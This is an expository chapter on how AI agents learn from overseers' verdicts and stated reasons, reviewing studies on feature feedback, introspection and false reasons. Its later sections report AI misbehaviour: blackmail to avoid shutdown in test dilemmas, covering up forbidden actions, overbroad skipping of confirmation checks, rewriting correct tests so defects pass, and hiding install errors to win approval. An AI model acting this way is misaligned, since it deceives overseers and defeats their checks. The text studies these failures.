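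Bar Oz and colleagues prove that the gap can be infinite. In their construction, a case is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, which we can read as a checklist of features. The correct label is the digit at one position, *n*, which the learner doesn't know. The learner starts with two labelled examples, the string of all 0s (label 0) and the string of all 1s (label 1).

With explanations, the learner can predict 0 every time and cite the string of all 0s. When it makes its first mistake, the teacher names the feature "there is a 1 at position *n*". The learner now knows the whole rule and makes no more mistakes.

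With labels alone, infinitely many positions are possible at the start. The adversary presents a string in which the digits at those positions alternate between 0 and 1, then declares the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. This rules out every second position, but infinitely many remain, so the adversary can do the same with a new string. For any method the learner uses, some sequence of cases therefore makes it wrong every time.

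These numbers exaggerate the benefit of explanations in everyday use, because real overseers don't deliberately choose the least helpful cases. They also depend on the teacher never giving a false reason.

A true explanation can also be useless. Bar Oz and colleagues consider a teacher who always names the feature "being this particular case". This feature is true of the new case and false of the cited one, as the protocol requires, but it applies to no other case. They prove that a learner with this teacher cannot guarantee fewer mistakes than a learner that gets only labels. An overseer who says "I rejected it because it was Tuesday's email to the accountant" gives the agent about as little help.

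An assistant learns different things depending on which earlier message it cites. If that message differs from the new one in several ways, the overseer can name any difference that matters to her. An assistant that wants to know about a particular feature, such as the recipient, can instead cite a message that differs only in that feature, so that she has just one difference to name.

### What people say when they can say anything

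Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, recorded how people teach when nobody tells them what kind of feedback to give. In each of 104 pairs, one person had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field and collect coloured shapes. The other person, who could see how many points each shape was worth, then sent the first person chat messages. A shape's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its form determined how many. Each pair played ten rounds.

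Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63 per cent of rounds. They described what was valuable in 34 per cent, for example "The light-blue squares are high valued". They said what the learner should have done, such as going to the top left corner, in only 6 per cent. Teachers tended to describe at first and switch to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, the teachers went back to describing.

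To learn from all three kinds of message, Sumers and colleagues used one equation:

ζ = *f* · *w* + noise

Here ζ is how positive or negative the message sounds, *w* lists what each feature is worth, and *f* records which features the message is about. For praise, *f* covers everything the robot collected. For an instruction, it covers the objects at the location the teacher mentioned, and for a description, it covers only the features she named.

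A verdict gives less information about the teacher's reasons than a description does. Suppose the learner collects a pink square and a blue circle, and the teacher says "Great job". The learner knows that the two together are worth something, but the circle may have lost points while the square gained more. If she says "pink squares are good" instead, the learner can assign all of the credit to pink squares.

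Sumers and colleagues then gave artificial learners one kind of message at a time. Their best learner averaged 58.2 per cent of the maximum score with descriptions, 50.4 per cent with praise and criticism, and 31.7 per cent with instructions. The game suited descriptions because a few easily named colours and shapes determined every reward. Praise might work better in a task where quality is hard to describe.

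### What an unmentioned feature means

The best learner also drew conclusions from what teachers left out. It assumed that a remark without clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", was a recommendation, and it lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher didn't mention. A version without these two assumptions scored only 40.6 per cent with descriptions. When people taught the learners live, the version with the assumptions scored 42.8 per cent and the version without them scored 34.7 per cent. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their points, had scored 44.3 per cent.

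*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) uses a similar inference to get more out of each comparison. Someone chooses between two mushrooms that differ in six features, including colour, weight and smell, and says which features decided her choice. If she mentions only colour, the learner assumes that she would have made the same choice with any of the other five features swapped between the mushrooms. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep those five, so one answer becomes 32 training comparisons.

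In simulations, this method combined with questions about each feature needed fewer comparisons than the standard approach of only asking which mushroom is better. It helped most when just one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people supported these results. Those who judged every feature separately found the task harder and took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty, though with 12 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference. The participants applied scoring rules the researchers had given them, so they knew their reasons exactly. People judging by their own taste may find their reasons harder to state.

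Peng and colleagues conclude only that the unmentioned features made no difference in this particular pair; the person may still care about them in others. Even this inference fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose the overseer prefers a short internal note with nothing private to a long client report for an outsider, and gives "client data" as her reason. With the recipients swapped, the method predicts that she would prefer a short outside note with nothing private to a long internal report with client data. But under rule PE she has no objection to either. The method treats each feature as adding a fixed amount to a total, whereas she objects only when client data and an outside recipient occur together. The assistant needs to ask whether the recipient would have made a difference before it treats her silence about it as evidence.

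The assistant also has to work out what her words refer to. Peng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn people's remarks about flights, such as a wish for few stops, into lists of relevant features, and their method still learned faster than one that used comparisons alone. "Client data" is harder to define than the number of stops. It certainly includes a tax number, but perhaps not a client's name in a calendar invitation. Even if the assistant knows which feature she cares about, it may still have to ask her to judge borderline cases to learn what the feature covers.

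### Adding information and directing the learner

Explanations can add information that the verdicts don't contain. They can also direct a learner to a feature that the verdicts reveal but that it would otherwise neglect. The infinite checklist shows only the first benefit, because its learner can consider every possible position. Neural networks tend to settle on whichever feature is easiest to learn, so directing them to a neglected one can help a great deal.

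An early set of experiments shows both effects. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. In one experiment, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent got the same reward whichever feature it used. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

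Agents trained on reward alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest of the three features. Other agents were also trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature. They chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, whether it was colour, shape or texture. The rewards were the same for every group, so the information about which feature to use came from the explanations. Each condition had only three training runs, but the difference between the groups was large.

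In the basic version of the task, one object was unique in a single respect, such as texture, and that respect changed from one episode to the next. Because the features weren't confounded, an agent could in principle have learned the task from rewards alone. But in a three-dimensional room, agents without explanations performed close to chance, while agents with them solved the task over 90 per cent of the time. In a simpler two-dimensional room, agents without explanations learned to use position and colour but mostly failed to learn shape and texture. Here the explanations helped by directing the agents to features they had neglected.

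Not just any extra data had this effect. Learning to reconstruct the whole image was no substitute for explanations, even though it gives an agent more information than a short sentence does. Explanations about objects that weren't in the room had no benefit, and those about what the agent had just done helped much more than those about other objects nearby. The agents benefited from learning to predict the explanations, but not from receiving them as an extra input, perhaps because an agent can easily ignore an input.

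In the most demanding task, the agent had to find out for itself which feature determined the reward. It had three practice trials in which it could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and then a final trial worth ten times as much. To do well, it had to create its own separating cases by making an object unique in one respect, seeing whether choosing that object earned a reward, and remembering the result. Only agents trained with explanations learned to do this, and they could then experiment without any explanations.

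These agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many similar sentences to learn from, while a person can learn from a single explanation. The explanations were also always correct, because a computer generated them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that human overseers can't explain everything, and that forcing a system to follow a simple explanation could do harm in a field where no simple explanation exists.

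The assistant that drafts messages already gives equal weight to P, E and L, so an explanation can only add information. A neural network trained on the same record might well settle on length, which is easier to detect than private data, and keep relying on it as long as it earned approval. The explanation "It contains client data" would then both add information and steer the network away from length.

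### Adding a reason that was not on the list

When the overseer explains her reasons, she can also name a feature that none of the agent's hypotheses include. If she unexpectedly approves of sending a client's file to the firm's outside lawyer, the agent knows that something is wrong with its hypotheses but not how to fix them. If she adds that the lawyer is bound to secrecy, the agent learns that it should consider whether the recipient has to keep the file confidential.

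*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes an agent that builds up its list of reasons in this way, and Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them, and the agent may also knock someone in by accident. It starts without any moral rules and learns them from an overseer, whom Dargasz calls the moral judge:

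1. The agent notes the morally relevant facts, for example that someone is in the water.
2. It applies the rules it has learned so far. Each has the form X → φ, where X is a reason and φ an obligation. If two obligations conflict, the higher-ranked rule wins, and if neither ranks higher, the agent picks one at random.
3. It acts on the result. If it has an obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, it does that instead of delivering the package. If it only has to avoid something, it continues with the delivery but leaves out the forbidden actions.
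4. If it violates an obligation, the judge tells it which one and gives the reason for it.
5. The agent adds this rule to its list and ranks it above the rules it had been following.

Suppose the agent knows that it should rescue people in the water and avoid knocking people off the bridge, but not which matters more. Someone is drowning, and the agent can reach them only by knocking someone else off the bridge. It happens to choose the rule against knocking people off, and steps aside. The judge replies that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was in the water. The agent now ranks rescuing people above not knocking them off the bridge.

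The judge named only a reason and an obligation. The agent worked out the ranking by comparing her answer with the rule it had followed. It therefore learned how the reasons combine, which is part of the rationale that a plain list leaves out.

The ranking is crude, though, because after one correction the agent will always put rescue first when the two obligations conflict, however likely or serious the harm on either side. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a problem for the approach. The wording of the reason matters too. If the overseer of the messages says "you should have sent the file, because he is a lawyer working for us", an assistant built like Dargasz's agent might send the same lawyer the files of clients he has nothing to do with.

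Dargasz's first tests showed that the agent could learn its obligations from this feedback and act on them. The judge in these tests was a computer program with fixed rules, so it never contradicted itself. *Acting for the Right Reasons* identifies inconsistency as a possible drawback of human feedback. If a judge put rescue first on Monday and the safety of people on the bridge first on Tuesday, each rule would end up ranked above the other.

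### Training language models with reasons

Large language models already know a lot about language and ethics, so developers can give them reasons in ordinary sentences. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested whether giving reasons works better than training on good behaviour alone. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Earlier models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

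They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to leave important decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The AI also behaved well in these responses, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. In a third set of data, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem and asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer.

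| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

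(A token is a word or part of a word.) The AI behaved well in every example in the second and third rows, so the difference between 15 and 3 per cent must come from what else the responses contained. The results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 examples, so the amount of data wasn't the cause. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions may also have changed the tone and care of the responses.

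The quality of the advice mattered more than the situations it was about. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no additional training. When the researchers instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was only 2 per cent.

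Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the model's results on those tests, but not in a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, although its training data looked least like the tests. We would expect this if the model had learned something about why blackmail is wrong, and not only to refuse in certain kinds of situations.

The explanations probably directed the model more than they informed it. In a sample of reasoning from before the training, the model notes that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but calls this a grey area and goes ahead because its goal is important. After training on the advice data, it considers its options and rejects blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy. The model could already recognize blackmail before the training, but it gave the objection too little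 weight. Two samples can't establish this, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

They also tried teaching the reasons without any example conversations. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, in which a narrator can explain why a character makes a decision. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think it is best to teach both the principles and the behaviour.

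These explanations differ from those in the rest of this section. Developers wrote the constitution and the instructions, Claude generated most of the text, and nobody told the model what it had done wrong in a particular case. The results are evidence that reasons in training data help a model behave well in new situations, but they don't show how much it would learn from an overseer who explained her verdicts one at a time.

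Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on cases. But shaping a model's character is close to what they did with the constitution and the stories, and Anthropic had used their techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Training on reasons worked better than training on cases in a direct comparison on older models, but a developer can't assume that a model trained on reasons will apply them wherever they are relevant.

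## Checking whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation helps the agent only if it gives the real reason for the overseer's judgement. Suppose the overseer stops the agent from sending an outsider a long report that contains a client's data. She says the report is too long, but her real objection is to sharing the data. The agent will cut the next report to a page and send it with the client's data still in it. The overseer need not be lying, because people often give sincere and confident explanations of their own judgements that are wrong.

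### Causes that people fail to report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects the classic evidence that a person's stated reason may not be the real one. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

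In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the scene equally moving with and without it, to within a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted a similar effect.

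Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their judgements. Instead, people infer them from a general theory about what usually causes such judgements, which anyone else could apply. Their reports are therefore accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, so the assistant can put some trust in the overseer's stated reason, "it contains client data", but very little in her assurance that it makes no difference which draft she reads first.

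Nisbett and Wilson admit that their evidence is biased, because they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is about. A shopper might know that the last pair struck her as the finest, for instance, without knowing why it did. Similarly, an overseer could be right that a draft seemed careless to her but wrong about what made it seem so.

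### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study showed that position had influenced the group, but not which individuals it had influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

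Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. In most of the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others mentioned features that only the original face had, so people sometimes still gave the real reason for their original choice.

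Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so. Hall (2010) reports a similar experiment with tastes and smells instead of faces, in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

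The choices in these experiments were quick and had nothing at stake, and an experienced overseer may remember her reasons better. The experiments show that the agent can't use fluency or confidence to tell a true explanation from a false one, but they don't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. Accurate records also matter, because if the assistant mixes up two drafts and asks the overseer why she approved the one she rejected, she may well give reasons for approving it.

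### Moral judgements without reasons

Sometimes people say that they have no reason. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed 31 American students about a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20 per cent of the students found this acceptable. The interviewer answered each objection with details from the story, and by the end 32 per cent found it acceptable. The others still condemned it, and many said that they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt concluded that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, most of the moral reasons that people give an agent may be made up after the judgement.

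Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that the students did have reasons, which the interviewer had ruled out. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. On average, these students gave 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but 17 students withdrew at least one reason, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer confronted 17 of them with this inconsistency, all 17 accepted that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most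 said that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm was done.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues used a stricter definition. They counted students as dumbfounded only if they thought the act harmless, thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone, and stubbornly condemned it anyway. Only one of 53 students met all three conditions.

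McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that someone can agree with a reason without basing a judgement on it. Their example is a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he agrees enthusiastically, but the crowd played no part in his decision. Their first study suggests that Royzman and colleagues' questions often pick up this kind of agreement. Of the 22 participants who said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 12 had endorsed a belief that Royzman and colleagues would count as a reason to condemn it.

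How many people count as dumbfounded therefore depends on how researchers decide who has a reason. When McHugh and colleagues excluded everyone who endorsed a reason, none of the remaining 14 participants was dumbfounded. When they excluded only those who had also given that reason in their own words, 8 of the remaining 52 said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. In a second study they also checked whether people applied the harm reason to other situations, and few consistently stated, endorsed and applied it. In an earlier replication, *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample admitted they had no reason.

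So the phenomenon is probably real, but much rarer than the original interviews suggested. It also matters less to an agent than to a moral philosopher. "Because it's incest" identifies the feature that moved the speaker, and an agent can use it to predict what she would say about other siblings, even though some of these studies count it as a failure to give a reason. She can't justify caring about that feature, but an agent can often manage without a justification, though one would help in unfamiliar cases, like that of the auditor whose contract allowed the firm to share data. The interviews also show how not to ask for reasons. An assistant that argues with every reason the overseer gives may end up with "I just don't like it" from someone who started with a good reason.

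### The cost of false reasons

Researchers can calculate how much harm an occasional false reason can do in discriminative feature feedback, where the teacher corrects each mistake by naming a feature that separates the new case from one the learner cited. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) assume that cases fall into *m* groups. Every case in a group has the same label, and each pair of groups with different labels has a single feature that separates them. For the overseer of the messages, *m* is 3 because she rejects messages with both P and E, approves messages without P, and approves messages without E. The teacher gives a label or a reason that doesn't fit the groups on at most *k* occasions, called *exceptions*.

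The learner could accept every exception as true and create new groups to fit it. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that if there are *d* features, a single exception can then turn one group into at least *d* + 1. Since the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of groups, the learner loses any useful guarantee when there are very many features.

Their own algorithm is slower to believe what it hears. It adds a feature to a rule only after the teacher has named it more than *s* times, where *s* is the largest number of exceptions that could all point to the same feature. It also deletes rules that attract too many reasons. However many features there are, it makes at most

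(*m* + *k*)((*s* + 1)(*m* − 1) + *k* + 2)

mistakes. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the learner can do better by believing each reason immediately and deleting a rule once it contains *m* features. A sound rule never needs more than *m* − 1, so a longer one must have come from an exception. This lowers the limit to

*m*(*m* − 1) + *mk*.

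With three groups and five exceptions that may all name the same feature, the first formula gives a limit of 152 mistakes and the second gives 21. With no exceptions, the second limit is six, compared with two for the best learner that knows the form of the overseer's rule in advance. Each exception raises the second limit by at most three. Sabato also has a method whose limit rises by only six mistakes per exception however large *m* is, but it requires every group to have its own label. An overseer who only says yes or no has two labels, so the method doesn't apply to her three groups.

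These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the cases. If the cases arrive at random and exceptions make up a fraction ε of them, Sabato proves that the learner's error rate can fall to ε. With three groups and exceptions in 5 per cent of cases, the error rate can fall to 5 per cent, whereas the previous limit would allow 15 per cent in the long run. The method first collects the features that the teacher often names as reasons. It then considers only rules made from those features and picks the one that agrees best with her verdicts. This is a sensible way to combine her reasons and verdicts, but nobody has yet found a fast algorithm for it.

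All these results assume that the teacher's reasons follow the group structure. Bar Oz and colleagues dropped that assumption. Let *d* now be the most mistakes that the best learner can make with a perfectly reliable teacher. If the learner makes *d* + 1 mistakes, there must have been an exception, so it can forget everything and start again. With *k* exceptions it restarts at most *k* times, so it makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes. They also constructed a problem in which every method can be made to err at least (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2 times, so no general method can do much better than restarting.

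If *d* = 10 and exceptions make up about 2.5 per cent of the rounds, the learner is wrong about 22.5 per cent of the time. Someone who copied the labels of the teacher who, in hindsight, fitted the feedback best would be wrong at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The gap of 20 percentage points doesn't shrink however long the learning goes on. By contrast, when a learner gets only labels and has a limited set of rules to consider, its number of mistakes beyond *k* need only grow with the square root of *k*, so the gap per round shrinks towards zero.

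The construction uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography that splits a secret into pieces so that *d* pieces reveal it and *d* − 1 reveal nothing. Each reason the teacher gives about one cited example is a piece of the true rule, and pieces from different examples don't combine. The adversary mislabels an example, and the learner cites it. The false label makes the reasons the learner then gets worthless, but the learner can't discover this until it has made *d* mistakes.

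No real overseer would explain herself this way, and Bar Oz and colleagues show that some kinds of teacher don't cause this problem. The assistant can also ignore reasons it doesn't trust and learn from verdicts alone, because there are only seven candidate rules.

### Testing a reason against a new verdict

The assistant can test the overseer's stated reason instead of simply believing or ignoring it. It can use the reason to predict a verdict she hasn't given yet, and see whether she gives it. Suppose again that she has rejected a long client report to an outsider and said it was too long.

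1. Turn her reason into a rule and find the strongest rival that fits the record. Here "too long" becomes rule L, and the rival is PE.
2. Choose a case on which they disagree. She would reject a long internal note with no client data under L and approve it under PE.
3. Write down both predictions before she sees the case, so that nobody can reinterpret her reason afterwards.
4. Mix the case in with her ordinary work, preferably some time later, and ask only for a verdict. Royzman and colleagues left four weeks between asking for students' verdicts and asking for their beliefs, partly to discourage them from justifying their earlier answers.
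5. Compare her verdict with the predictions, and try a second case if a lot depends on the answer.

Suppose the assistant thinks that her stated reason is the real one with probability 0.7 and that PE is her rule with probability 0.3. It also assumes that she gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. If she rejects the note, the probability that length is her real reason rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95.

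If she approves it, the probability falls to 0.21, and after a second failed prediction to 0.03.

When several overseers apply the same policy, a developer can use the design of the *Rabbit, Run* study. Half of the overseers judge a draft with the feature and the other half judge the same draft without it, so no overseer can tell which feature is being tested or adjust her verdict to match what she said earlier.

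The people and models that judge AI answers need the same check, because the priorities that PRISM's participants stated and the reasons that o3 listed may not be what produced their choices. A developer can test a model's reason by changing the feature the model cited and asking for a new verdict. This is easier than testing a person, because the developer can start a new session in which the model has no record of its earlier explanation.

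### When the reason and the verdict disagree

If the overseer approves the long internal note, she may have misreported her reason. If her later verdicts consistently depend on client data and the recipient, the assistant should forecast them with PE and disregard what she said about length. But it shouldn't act on every pattern that predicts her approval. Suppose she tends to approve whichever draft she reads last, much as the shoppers favoured the last pair of stockings. The assistant could exploit this by putting its favourite draft at the end. Since she would hardly accept reading order as a reason, the assistant should tell her about the pattern and vary the order.

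Her reason may also be true but incomplete. If she had said "it contains client data" and later approved an internal memo with client data in it, the assistant would be wrong to conclude that client data doesn't matter to her. It should compare the memo with the report, notice that the recipients differ, and ask her whether that made the difference. Failed predictions caused by a missing condition tend to share a feature, such as an internal recipient, while those caused by slips are more scattered.

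Sometimes the verdict is wrong, as with the attachment the overseer never opened. The assistant should then follow her reason rather than the verdict, and warn her before it sends anything.

Because these explanations call for different responses, the assistant usually has to show her the conflict and ask. Royzman and colleagues did this with the four students in their third study who condemned Julie and Mark even though their own earlier answers gave them no grounds to. One withdrew her verdict. Another kept the verdict and gave up the principle that only harmful acts are wrong. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks and didn't condemn the act himself. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but changed nothing.

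McHugh and colleagues point out that such a conversation puts people under pressure to be consistent. An answer given under that pressure may be a new decision rather than a report of what moved the person before. The assistant can still act on the answer, since the overseer is entitled to change her mind, but it should test the revised reason on another new case. Until she answers, it should send a disputed message only if the chance that she would object is below one in eleven, assuming the stakes used earlier.

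If an overseer reacts like the fourth student, her verdict and her principle contradict each other, and no single rationale explains both. The assistant can repeat her verdict in cases just like the one she judged, but it has to ask her about other cases.

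## How agents learn the wrong reason, and how to detect it

An agent may learn the wrong reason even when the overseer knows her own reasons and applies them in every verdict. This can happen because an irrelevant feature always accompanies the one she cares about, because she approves of behaviour that only looks good, or because the training rewards or penalises a part of the behaviour that she did not mean to judge. The agent's approval ratings can be excellent in each case, so a developer has to find the error some other way.

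### Features that occur together

Suppose a developer trains the assistant on its original record, in which every message has all three features or none, and the assistant learns to withhold messages longer than a page and send all others. It agrees with the overseer, whose rule is PE, on every message in the record but on only four of the eight possible kinds of message. It needlessly withholds long internal memos with client data, long newsletters to outsiders, and long internal notes with nothing private in them. It also mistakenly sends short notes to outsiders that contain client data.

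An agent may rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did when they chose by colour. Testing the assistant on messages held out from the record would not reveal the mistake, because those messages contain the same correlations as the rest of the record, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien and colleagues found reward functions that predicted test comparisons almost perfectly but led to bad behaviour when an agent maximised them. The agent reached situations that were unlike the training data and had a high learned reward but a low true reward. The same could happen with the messages. An assistant that learned L can raise its score by cutting every report to a page, including long client reports to outsiders. The record contains no short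 reports of that kind, but they could become common after training.

Language models can also make this mistake without further training, by misinterpreting what a user has approved. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry notes from one session to the next. In one experiment, an agent asked for confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, the researchers gave the same model this note and a far more serious task, in which it should have asked the user or run a check before acting. A model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9.

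Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1 per cent of the time without a note. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of episodes, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. Every chore was trivial, so the user's reply could equally have meant that they didn't want to confirm trivial things or that they didn't want to confirm anything. The models mostly wrote down the broader reason, and 93 per cent of 599 notes covered more than the user had agreed to.

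Careless note-taking was only part of the problem. The two models still skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of episodes when Liang and colleagues gave them the complete transcript instead of a note. An agent can therefore have an accurate record of what the user said and still apply it too widely.

Another of their experiments confounded two features of software tests. The agent repaired a series of small programs in which the code was correct and a test was out of date, so changing the test was right. In later tasks the test was correct and the code was broken; for example, a permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown role. Agents given their own notes from the repairs rewrote the correct tests so that they no longer caught such defects. The notes also raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent on a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification. Claude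 Fable 5's rate hardly changed there, so the mistake is not inevitable.

### Behaviour that looks good to the overseer

The overseer may not see everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this with a course of events *s*, the part *o* that the overseer sees, and the total reward G(*s*). Since she doesn't know *s*, she forms a belief B(*s′* | *o*) about what might have happened and judges by its expected value:

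G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | *o*) G(*s′*),

where the sum runs over every possible course of events *s′*. In a comparison, she is more likely to prefer whichever behaviour has the higher G_obs. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true reward. The agent then learns to do what looks best to her.

In one of their examples, an agent installs two programs on a computer, and the overseer reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the first program always installs correctly and the second installs correctly half the time. A successful second installation is worth 4 to her, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. If the log doesn't mention the second program, she thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the agent hid a failure and a 0.9 probability that it never tried. The silence then looks like

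0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6,

which is better than an error message.

| What the agent does about the second program | Average true value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try to install it | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1 | 1.7 |

She would be best off if the agent tried and showed its errors, but it learns from her approval to hide them. If she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above one third, silence would look worse to her than an error message, and the agent would learn to report errors. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this example, the agent's behaviour changed at the threshold their theory predicted.

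They define two errors that she can make about a course of events:

- overestimation: E⁺(*s*) = max(0, G_obs(*s*) − G(*s*))
- underestimation: E⁻(*s*) = max(0, G(*s*) − G_obs(*s*))

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its behaviour looks better to her than the best possible behaviour would, and she overestimates it more on average. The agent that hides errors does this. She overestimates its behaviour by an average of 0.5 × (−0.6 + 6) = 2.7, compared with 0 for the agent that shows them. The definition depends only on these effects, so an agent can meet it without intending to deceive.

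*Overjustification* means that the agent gives up real value so that the person rating its work will underestimate that work less. Suppose a successful silent installation is worth 4 to her, one with a long log she would rather not read is worth 3, and no attempt is worth 0. If she thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, she rates a silent success at 2, so the agent learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

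They prove that these are the only two ways an agent can go wrong in their model, and that an agent can go wrong in both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees. It covers every case in which what looks best to her isn't actually best, and what is actually best doesn't look best to her. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation.

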